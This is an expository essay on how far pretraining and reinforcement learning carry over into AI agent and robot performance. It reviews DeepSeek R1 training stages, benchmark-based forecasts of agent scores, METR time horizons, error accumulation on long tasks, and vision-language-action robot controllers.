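Pass@k can overstate a base model's ability if the answers are easy to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem within 1,000 attempts 63% of the time. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the coding results, because a guess is unlikely to produce a program that passes its tests.

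*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that RL can go beyond the base model if it uses a curriculum, a planned order for the training problems. The order could plausibly help. If a problem needs three tricks, and the model finds each one once in 1,000 attempts, it will find all three together about once in a billion attempts. But if easier problems need only the first trick, the model can learn that one after a few thousand attempts, then the second, then the third. It can then solve a problem that the base model would almost never have solved.

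Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution, including a proof that nobody has found. If that counts as already having the ability, no experiment could show that RL added one. A useful test is whether RL lets the model solve problems that the original model couldn't solve in as many attempts as someone could practically run and check.

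For an agent, reliability may matter more than what it could do in 1,000 attempts. Someone who can check answers can run a base model many times and keep a correct one, but extra attempts help much less without a checker. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from before the company's long-reasoning models, the AIME score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. An agent that sends emails or deletes files often can't retry. RL that raised a success rate from 1% to 90% would therefore make a great practical difference, even if it added no new ability by the pass@k standard.

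Claims about RL need some caution. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several small models that other groups had trained with RL, all starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. One group had reported gains of 10 to 15% on mathematics tests, but the retest found no statistically significant improvement. Two other models did better on the 2024 AIME problems than on the 2025 ones, which suggests that their developers had fitted them to the older test. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly on all the tests.

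### Separating the contributions

Some researchers argue that training on fixed data is the best way to turn computing power into intelligence, and they expect large predictors to keep providing most of the capability even in systems that act. They cite GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, where pretraining used 99.9% of the computation and a small amount of further training made the model useful as a chatbot.

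Even if the 99.9% figure is right for GPT-3.5, it describes a chatbot from 2022, before large-scale RL became a standard way to build agents. A training stage's share of computation is also a poor measure of how much it contributes. R1-Zero scored 15.6% on AIME before RL, but without pretraining it would have scored close to zero however long the RL ran. Most of its final score required both stages, so there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

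The effect of adding one more training stage to a given model is easier to measure. DeepSeek trained several models from the same DeepSeek-V3-Base, and *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports scores for each stage. The table also includes scores for DeepSeek-V3, a chatbot trained from the same base. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs in open-source software, and Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages. All figures are percentages.

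| Model | How DeepSeek trained it from the base | AIME 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | Aider-Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | Chatbot training, including reasoning examples from an internal R1 model | 39.2 | 42.0 | 49.6 |
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9 | 43.2 | 12.2 |
| R1 Dev1 | Thousands of worked examples | 59.0 | 39.6 | 6.7 |
| R1 Dev2 | Dev1 plus RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 44.6 | 25.6 |
| R1 Dev3 | About 800,000 worked examples | 78.1 | 45.6 | 44.8 |
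| R1 | Dev3 plus more RL | 79.8 | 49.2 | 53.3 |

The step from Dev1 to Dev2 shows the effect of RL most clearly, because RL was the only thing DeepSeek added. It raised the AIME score by 15 points and the SWE-bench score by 5. Similarly, R1 scored twice as high as V3 on AIME but only 7 points higher on SWE-bench and 4 points higher on Aider-Polyglot. DeepSeek attributed its modest results in software engineering to having very little RL training data for it. According to DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3, the company trained V3 partly on reasoning examples that an internal R1 model had generated, so the gap between R1 and V3 probably understates what R1's reasoning training added.

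RL of this kind therefore helps most with the tasks it trains on, at least at this scale. This matters for tool AI because a developer might use RL to build a better question-answerer without intending to build an agent. In DeepSeek's case, the step from Dev1 to Dev2 added only 5 points on real software bugs. The table has no score for the base model, so it is unclear how much of the SWE-bench scores came from pretraining.

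The SWE-bench column is also only a partial test of agency, because DeepSeek obtained the scores with Agentless, a program that takes a model through a fixed sequence of steps to find and repair a bug. The model writes the repair but does not decide what to do next. R1 could not use tools such as search engines and calculators. Guo and colleagues expected to fix this in the next version, because they thought RL environments for tool use would not be hard to build.

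Prediction training can also transfer abilities that a model learned through RL. In distillation, developers train one model to predict the outputs of another. DeepSeek used the roughly 800,000 examples from R1's development to train Qwen2.5-32B by prediction alone, and it reached 72.6% on AIME 2024. Long RL training on the same base model reached only 47.0%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* also found that distillation can give a model new patterns of reasoning, while the RL it tested did not. So once someone has trained a strong model with RL, others can copy much of its ability into a smaller one without running RL themselves.

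Starting with a base model and a working recipe, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL in about 198 hours, or just over eight days, on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. That run used 101,000 chip-hours. Training both R1-Zero and R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek valued at $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. These figures exclude the cost of building the base model, researchers' salaries, and failed experiments on smaller models. They also are for training on mathematics and coding questions, and an attempt at a long agent task costs more.

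### Deployed agents and their shared models

Early agents owed their behaviour mostly to scaffolds. Sang and colleagues describe a shift from these to agents whose developers have trained the model itself to plan, use tools and manage its memory. They write the older design as

a = f(π),

where π is the language model's own way of choosing outputs, and f is the code around it that settles the final action a. In the newer design the model chooses the action directly, so the agent's policy simply is π. Google's first research agent, for example, followed a sequence of searches that engineers had laid out. OpenAI later built one by further training o3, a model that it had already trained with RL to reason and use tools.

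Researchers use RL here because the web has many finished reports but few complete records of how somebody searched, read, changed their mind and then wrote one. Sang and colleagues think having people write out such records for every task would be too expensive and often impossible. RL requires only a way to judge the result. Pretraining on finished text can therefore give an agent much of the knowledge it needs, but less practice at doing research.

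*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent AI agent products as of the end of 2025. To qualify, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls in a row without help, change things on a computer and handle general-purpose tasks. Nearly all of the 30 relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models.

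Because so few models underlie these agents, an improvement to one model can reach many agents at once. Nine of the 30 products let users choose among models from different companies, so users may be able to upgrade just by changing a setting. Some of the products began as non-agentic systems. ChatGPT and Perplexity both launched in 2022, and their developers added agent functions later. ChatGPT now has one interface for tasks ranging from answering a question to acting on websites.

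The index covers popular, general-purpose products and leaves out agents that only write code and agents that companies keep for internal use. It also covers finished models, which have had a good deal of training since they were base models, so it is strong evidence that chatbots and agents share models but weaker evidence about pure predictors. An agent company can switch to a new GPT or Claude model almost immediately because OpenAI or Anthropic has already trained it to follow instructions and use tools. If a developer released only a base model, someone would have to do that training first.

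## How closely agent performance follows general ability

A company that moves its agent to a newer model usually expects the agent to improve, even if the model's developer advertised only better exam scores. Researchers can check this expectation because they measure both non-agentic and agentic performance. In non-agentic tests, a model is graded on its answers to questions, while in agent tests it also has tools and many steps, and is graded on what it accomplishes.

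### Predicting agent scores from exam scores

Much of this research uses principal component analysis, which starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each test. It finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, then the one that captures the most remaining variation, and so on, until a few numbers per model can approximate the whole table.

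Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the test scores of 77 base models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that a developer trains in much the same way at different sizes. The tests covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The first component, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three accounted for about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the computation used in training.

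They then used the three components to predict how well chat models would do as agents, with the formula

agent score ≈ σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α).

Each S is one of the model's components, the β weights and α come from fitting the data, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The agent scores came from two collections of tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. For each collection, Ruan and colleagues held back the top 10% of models, fitted the formula to the weaker ones, and used it to predict the scores of the held-back models. The predictions were accurate, although the held-back models scored more than 10 points higher than the others. Programming ability had a large weight on both collections.

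This is a small test, because the only held-back models were GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. It also dates from a time when few developers trained models specifically for agentic tasks, and agents relied almost entirely on their models' general ability.

If we read the formula causally, it is a strong claim about spillover. An agent's score would depend only on the three components, so any work that raises them should also improve agents, even if the developer didn't intend it.

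*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of predicting future test scores from either a model's release date or its training computation. Two methods predicted the test score directly. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability, then used that to predict the test score. This measure was either the first principal component or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

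To check the methods, the researchers repeatedly fitted them to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones, using 38 models in all. Predicting the first component from release date, and then the test score from that component, gave a typical error of 8.2 percentage points for the leading models. Using Elo instead of the first component gave an error of 9.5 points, and using release date alone gave 12.5. But all six tests were non-agentic, so these errors don't show how well the methods work for agents.

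For the agent forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used Elo, since nearly all leading models had a rating. They ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, and on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Their scaffold was simple: a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, supplied scores on RE-Bench, which consists of machine-learning research tasks. These were the forecasts for January 2026:

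| Test | Simple scaffold | Best public scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | 0.73 | no forecast |

On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast for simple scaffolds was much too low. Anthropic reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, using a scaffold with only two tools. The forecast for the best scaffolds was closer but probably a little high, since Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. These are the company's own figures. Both models could reason at length before acting, and Pimpale and colleagues had warned that such models might beat their forecasts, because they had fitted nearly all the forecasts to models that improved mainly through pretraining.

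We can't tell from the miss which step of the forecast failed. General ability may have risen faster than expected, or agents may have become better at a given level of general ability. In the second case, the link between general ability and agent performance depends on how developers train their models, and it can change when they adopt a new method.

### One general factor and a smaller agentic one

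*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, repeated this kind of analysis with newer and harder tests, many of them agentic. It used the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which then combined 39 tests into one score. The first principal component accounted for about half the variation. Its main tests all had positive weights of similar size, including science questions (0.30), SWE-bench Verified (0.23) and very hard mathematics (0.19). Models that did well on one therefore tended to do well on the others.

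Another component separated agentic skills from some other skills. Its weights were positive for office work in a simulated company, operating a desktop computer and building factories in the video game Factorio, and negative for understanding video, visual physics puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The five models with the highest values on this component were all versions of Claude, which explains the paper's title.

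This component was small. Epoch compared it with the components that appear in random data of the same shape and judged it borderline significant, but didn't say what percentage of the variation it explains. A low value doesn't mean that a model is a poor agent, because the component measures whether a model is better at agentic work than its general score would suggest. GPT-5 was among the five lowest, although it was a very capable agent for its time.

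Epoch offered two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Scores would look much the same in both worlds, but spillover would be large in the deep one and small in the contingent one.

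The agentic component is weak evidence for the contingent world, in which skills don't all come from the same source. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch saw stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on RL environments for particular industries, which would be less necessary if skills did share a source. Still, training in one industry might help in others.

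Psychologists face a similar ambiguity with human intelligence tests. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology describes how abilities correlate, not how many abilities someone has. A model could learn many skills one by one without having a general ability that produces them.

### The capability index and the time horizon

The most widely cited measure of agents is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. METR pays experts to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the agent several times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the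 experts' times.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no natural unit. For each test, Epoch AI fits a curve that converts an index value into an expected score. This lets it compare models that never took the same tests.

Epoch has also used the index to predict METR's horizons. According to Aigazine, the index accounted for 92% of the variation in horizons (R² = 0.92). But the prediction for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 2.6 hours, while METR first measured 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Because horizons have grown from minutes to many hours, a fit this good overall can still be off by a factor of nearly two for one model.

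Opus 4.5 did better than its general score predicted, as one might expect of a Claude model, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse. Commenters on tdko's forum thread noted that Gemini was well ahead of OpenAI's o3 on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, yet its METR horizon was only 39 minutes, against about 90 for o3. Among models of similar age, general ability predicts agent performance much less reliably than the R² suggests.

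Over longer periods, the two measures have continued to rise together. The index was 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about three and a half hours on the tasks it used in January 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a human working week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled about three and a half times while the index rose 17 points, or roughly once every five points. This rate is rough because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

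The index also includes SWE-bench Verified and other agent tests, so some of the agreement is between one set of agent tests and another. Measuring how well non-agentic scores predict horizons would require recalculating the index without those tests.

METR is open about the weaknesses of its own measure:

- In 2026 it marked all values above 16 hours as unreliable on the tasks it was then using, because too few of them were long enough. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.
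- The results depend on the tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131.
- The tasks are self-contained and a program can mark them. Most real work is messier, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by orders of magnitude.

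*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The steep rise in time horizons may therefore apply mainly to tasks with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to use for RL.

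*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from the same month, compared such forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. It argued that METR's horizons, and horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index, greatly overstate the length of research tasks that agents can finish in practice. So an index that predicts METR's results well may still be poor at predicting how agents perform on real work.

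There is also some doubt about whether the agreement between the measures independently confirms that progress sped up. Epoch AI found that the index and METR's horizon both began to rise faster in 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. But *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that both measures rely on benchmarks, and that the choice of benchmarks depends partly on what current models can do. The same flaw in measurement could therefore make both appear to speed up.

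### Why small gains can greatly lengthen tasks

One reason to expect general progress to help agents a great deal is that errors accumulate. If any mistake ruins the task, as in the earlier 20-step example, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task it completes half the time:

t = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

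If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, and any error fails the task, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, that length rises to 693 steps. The improvement on a test of single steps is less than one percentage point, and a person asking the model single questions might hardly notice it, but an agent built on the same model could complete tasks ten times as long. When errors are rare, the task length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

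Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived this formula and then tested models on long tasks. To measure only whether a model can carry out a plan, they supplied the plan and all the knowledge it needed. Each model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn it got one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

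One study tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models kept the running total correct for many more turns, even though the task required no extra knowledge. This supports the idea that a better pretrained model can perform much better on long tasks while performing only slightly better on short ones.

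However, the models did much worse than the formula predicts from their first-turn accuracy. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a success rate below 50% within 15 turns, whereas with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn this would have taken 69 turns. Its average accuracy per turn must have been about 95.5% or less, so it became less accurate as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. The models did worse at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. Very large models were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse as errors increased. A model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text may follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. This resembles the problem that Ortega's group at DeepMind described, in which a model treats its own guesses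 as evidence.

Qwen3 models trained with RL to reason before answering did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because RL trains a model to get the task right rather than to continue the text, or because the earlier reasoning was left out of the history.

Reasoning also made a large difference when models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could add at most six when it answered directly, while DeepSeek-R1 handled over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base model, so the gap between them must come from later training rather than better pretraining.

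The dictionary task is much simpler than most agents' work, and Sinha and colleagues regard success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. On real tasks, the assumption of independent errors can fail. If one error makes another more likely, agents fail sooner than the formula predicts. An agent that can notice and undo a mistake, as a coding agent can after a failed test, can finish longer tasks than the formula predicts.

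Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. On METR tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would get the same result on all six attempts, METR's usual number, for only about 3% of tasks. Many of its failures must come from something it cannot do at all, so making it more reliable at the other steps would not help on those tasks.

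METR's results for Opus 4.5 also don't fit a constant error rate. If the model made independent errors at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of its 50% horizon. That is about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. The formula helps explain why small gains can matter so much, but it is a poor basis for calculating how much a better predictor would lengthen the tasks an agent can complete.

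### Why correlation does not measure spillover

General ability could predict agent performance without contributing to it, because a laboratory with more computing power, better staff and another year of experience will probably improve both. Similarly, newer cars tend to have better brakes and better radios, so brake quality predicts radio quality across model years, even though better brakes do not improve the radio.

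Suppose an agent's score depends on the quality of its pretraining, G, and the amount of agent training it received, A:

agent score = b × G + c × A.

Suppose a model's agent score is bG + cA, where G measures the quality of its pretraining and A the amount of agent training. The spillover from pretraining is then b. But developers with better pretrained models also tend to do more agent training, so A is roughly kG. Across released models, the agent score therefore rises by about b + ck for each unit of G. If b is 0.2, c is 0.8 and k is 1, the score rises one for one with G, but only a fifth of the gain comes from pretraining. Agent scores could correlate almost perfectly with G even if b were zero.

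In one comparison, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories, where 1 would mean that two tests rank all models identically. But Epoch AI cautions that correlations are higher when the models come from a wide range of years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. It gives METR's time horizons as an example.

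Better agents may in turn improve general ability. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on an index of benchmarks, and that about 80% of the speedup came from using AI in research. METR called this share very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public report. Anthropic's researchers used AI mostly as an assistant, but if agents take over more of the work, better agents will increasingly lead to better predictors.

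For these reasons, the correlation is best treated as a rough upper limit on spillover. The true spillover could be higher, because noise in the scores can lower the measured correlation. Two base models with equal test scores can also respond differently to RL, as the OctoThinker checkpoints did.

An experiment could separate these causes by varying pretraining while holding agent training fixed. A developer could remove records of agents at work from the pretraining data, then save versions of one base model after, say, 2, 4, 8 and 16 trillion tokens. Researchers would give each version the same non-agentic tests, then train it as an agent with the same tasks, number of attempts and scaffold, and measure its horizon on new tasks. They would repeat the agent training several times, because RL results vary between runs.

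The developer should also train each version with several different amounts of agent training. If the 16-trillion-token version needs only a third as much agent training as the 8-trillion-token version to reach the same horizon, the extra pretraining has saved two thirds of the agent training. Researchers could convert this saving into months by estimating how long developers would have taken to triple their agent training.

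Holding the training fixed is hard because the best settings for one base model may be poor for another. Researchers could give every version the same budget for finding good settings. Gandhi, Wang and their colleagues ran experiments with a similar design, but with small models and mathematical tasks. Repeating them with large models and agent tasks that last for hours would cost far more.

If the four versions had similar horizons, shared causes would probably explain most of the correlation across released models. If their horizons differed as much as those of released models with the same gaps in general ability, pretraining could explain nearly all of it.

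## Predictive models in robot control, simulated training worlds and grading

Most of the agents discussed so far act by writing text, which language models learn to predict. Robots act through motor commands, which are almost absent from web pages. If predictive models also speed up progress in robotics, the spillover from non-agentic AI extends well beyond agents built on chatbots. Predictive models can also help train an agent without becoming part of it, by simulating a world for it to practise in, writing its tasks or grading its attempts.

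### From pictures and text to movements

A vision-language model takes in images and text and outputs text, such as an answer to a question about a photograph. In 2023 Google DeepMind turned two of these models into robot controllers by writing the robot's movements as text. In *RT-2* (2023), Brohan, Brown and colleagues write each command as eight whole numbers. The first indicates whether the task is finished. Three give the distance to move the gripper in each direction, three give the angles to turn it, and the last sets how far it opens. The range of each number except the first is divided into 256 equal steps, so if the gripper could move 20 centimetres in one direction, each step would be about 0.8 millimetres.

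Each training example pairs a camera image and an instruction, such as "pick up the apple", with the command from a recorded demonstration. The model learns to predict that command one number at a time, as it earlier learned to predict words. The developers kept the original web data in the mixture so that the model would retain what it had learned from them. Robot records made up half to two thirds of the mixture. Brohan and colleagues called the result a vision-language-action model, a name still in use.

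The demonstrations came from 13 robots working in an office kitchen over 17 months. An earlier controller, RT-1, learned from the same robot data without starting from a vision-language model. On familiar tasks, RT-1 succeeded 92% of the time, and the two versions of RT-2 succeeded 91% and 93% of the time. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-1 succeeded 32% of the time and both versions of RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time. Other instructions, such as moving a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, required knowledge that the robot data did not contain. The two versions of RT-2 scored 60% and 40% on these, and RT-1 scored 17%.

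Brohan and colleagues also trained a 5-billion-parameter version from scratch, and it succeeded in 9% of unfamiliar cases, compared with 44% for the pretrained version. This comparison exaggerates the value of pretraining, because there was far too little robot data to train a network that large from scratch. RT-1, with 35 million parameters, did much better with the same data. The gap between RT-1's 32% and RT-2's 62% is a fairer estimate, although the two designs differ in other ways. Starting from a pretrained model with 55 billion parameters instead of 5 billion raised success in unfamiliar cases from 44% to 63% with no extra robot data.

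The spillover from web data in 2023 helped RT-2 recognise what to do, but taught it almost nothing about how to do it. The robot learned no new movements and could not fold a towel, wipe a surface or reliably grasp an object by its handle. When it had to push a pen instead of the blocks it had practised on, the pen rolled off the table.

### Robot models in 2026

By 2026 robots could fold laundry. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that is built on Gemma 3, Google's 4-billion-parameter vision-language model. A smaller network attached to Gemma outputs 50 movements at a time, about one second's worth on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and then the controller calculates the next batch.

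Physical Intelligence also uses a second predictor, an image generator that other developers had pretrained on web data. The company trained it further to draw what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later. Given the instruction "open the fridge door", it draws the door open with the gripper on the handle. The controller then has the easier problem of finding movements that lead from the current picture to the generated one. In one test the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although the training data only showed food going the other way. The generated pictures were critical to its success because the image generator could draw an arrangement that no robot had demonstrated.

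The most impressive result came from a large two-armed industrial robot. Physical Intelligence had collected laundry data only with smaller, lighter robots, but the controller folded a shirt with this one in 80% of attempts. Ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours' experience with other robots but had never folded a shirt with this one, succeeded in 80.6%. The controller also gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms, while operators of the small robots approached it at an angle. This is somewhat more than RT-2 achieved, since its movements were limited to those in its robot data.

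The robot data had also improved, so it is hard to say how much of this improvement came from better predictors. Ai and colleagues used demonstrations from many kinds of robot, videos of people doing chores, failed attempts and recordings of earlier controllers, some of them trained with RL. They labelled the robot recordings with speed, quality from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. During use, the operator asks the controller for quality 5 and no mistakes. Adding lower-quality data with these labels kept improving the controller on laundry, whereas adding it without them could make the controller worse.

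Variety in the robot data also mattered. Ai and colleagues trained one controller without the most varied fifth of the data and another without a random fifth. The first performed far worse on new tasks, so the robot's success on those tasks did not come only from Gemma's knowledge of the world.

However, language replaced some robot data. The controller could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when given only that instruction, but it could when a person talked it through the steps. Ai and colleagues then trained a language model on the person's instructions, without any new demonstrations of movement, and it could direct the robot about as well as the person had.

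Ai and colleagues note that developers sometimes train general robot controllers from scratch, but more often start from a vision-language model or a video generator. Physical Intelligence has many competitors. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) cites Nvidia's GR00T N1, for humanoid robots, and Qwen-VLA, which aims to cover many kinds of robot with one model. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which, according to its title, draws on over 100,000 hours of real-world robot trajectories. If each robot records for 2,000 hours a year, collecting that much would take 50 robots a year. Xiaomi would have little reason to collect this data if pretraining on web data were enough.

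### Learning to act from video

Video shows how objects move and what people do with them, so it might supply some of the physical knowledge that web text and photographs lack. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta, tested this by training a model to predict hidden parts of videos. The training used more than a million hours of video, but no robot and no action data. The model predicts a compressed description of the hidden part rather than its exact pixels, so it can ignore details like the position of every blade of grass.

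The developers then froze that model and trained a smaller network on top of it with under 62 hours of video from a robot arm, together with the arm's recorded positions. This network predicts what the scene will look like after a given movement. A planning program gives it a picture of the goal and chooses the movements a₁ to a_T that minimise

‖P(a₁…a_T; current scene) − goal scene‖₁,

where P is the predicted scene and the bars measure its distance from the goal. The robot makes the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again. This is the same conversion as in the server example, with closeness to a picture in place of the probability of success.

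Meta tested the system in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data. It picked up a cup and placed it correctly in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%. Octo, a robot controller pretrained on over a million robot recordings, succeeded in 15% and 10% of attempts. These percentages are rough, with only 20 attempts per object, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Octo imitates operators instead of planning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the video.

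Training on more video did not guarantee better robot control. Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, did worse than V-JEPA 2 at handling objects when Meta adapted it to the same robot. Cosmos also took four minutes to evaluate 800 candidate movements, while V-JEPA 2 evaluated about 8,000 in 16 seconds. Predicting every pixel is useful for generating video, but planning a robot's movements doesn't require most of that detail.

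People also did part of the system's planning by supplying pictures of the intermediate steps for each pick-and-place task. With only one goal picture, the system grasped the box in 25% of attempts. It was also sensitive to camera position, and the developers tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

An older approach to learning from video is to guess the missing actions. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI did this for the video game Minecraft in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022). They paid people to play while a program recorded every key press and mouse movement, and trained a model to infer each action from the frames before and after it. Inferring an action is much easier than choosing one, because the later frames show its result. For example, if the view swings left, the player moved the mouse left. They then used this model to label the actions in a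 huge collection of online gameplay videos, and trained a second model on those videos to imitate the players. With further training by RL, the second model learned tasks that a model trained with RL from scratch could not.

Later results make the online video look less important. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) compared agents that never practised in the game itself. OpenAI's agent, which had learned from 270,000 hours of labelled online video, usually got no further than making sticks. An agent with a newer design did better by imitating only the paid players' recordings, about 2,500 hours in total, so better methods and accurate labels helped more than having over a hundred times as much video.

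### Can Wikipedia help a robot walk?

Pretraining can also help for reasons that have little to do with what the predictor knows. Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, started from language models and trained them to control simulated walking robots and play Atari games. Offline RL means learning from a fixed set of recordings, with no new practice. They wrote each recording as a sequence

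R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …,

where s is the situation, a is the action and R is the total reward still to come. The model learns to predict the actions. To use it, one sets R to a high value, and the model outputs an action that would usually precede a high reward. The quality labels in π0.7 do a similar job.

On the walking tasks, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance, the same method without language pretraining scored an average of 74.7. Pretraining on Wikipedia raised this to 78.3, and starting from OpenAI's GPT-2 raised it to 80.1. A model that OpenAI had pretrained on images scored only 3.7. Language pretraining also made learning three to six times faster, and on one task it cut the training time from over three hours to 43 minutes.

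These gains may be smaller than reported. Reid and colleagues took the 74.7 from an earlier paper instead of rerunning that method. Their speed test compared their own code with the earlier group's code and left out six hours of Wikipedia pretraining, though a developer could spread that time over many tasks.

The result seems to hold up, since *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (2022) reached comparable scores using the original code. The explanation is more doubtful. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that pretraining also helps when the data are meaningless sequences of 100 symbols, in which a random table sets the chance that one symbol follows another. The benefit may therefore come from preparing a network to process sequences of any kind, in which case a better language model would not necessarily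 be better at controlling a walker. GPT-2 was 144 times larger than the Wikipedia model but scored less than two points higher.

### Practising in a learned world

A robot that learns by trial and error can break things, and someone has to reset the scene after each attempt. A world model lets an agent practise in simulation instead. Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind built such a system, Dreamer 4, and tested it on Minecraft.

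The researchers first trained a world model to predict the next frames of gameplay video from the previous frames and the player's actions. They then added outputs that predict what a human player would do in a given task and whether the player would earn a reward. In the last stage of training, the agent played inside the world model. It chose an action, the model generated the next frame, and the agent chose again. The reward output scored the simulated play, and another output estimated the rewards that would come after the simulation stopped. RL used both to improve the agent's choices. The agent did not enter the real game until the final test.

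That test was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced human about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of 1,000 games, made an iron one in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. That is a low rate, but no earlier agent had found a diamond without practising in the real game. Compared with imitation alone, practice in the world model helped most at the hardest stages, where there were fewer good examples to copy.

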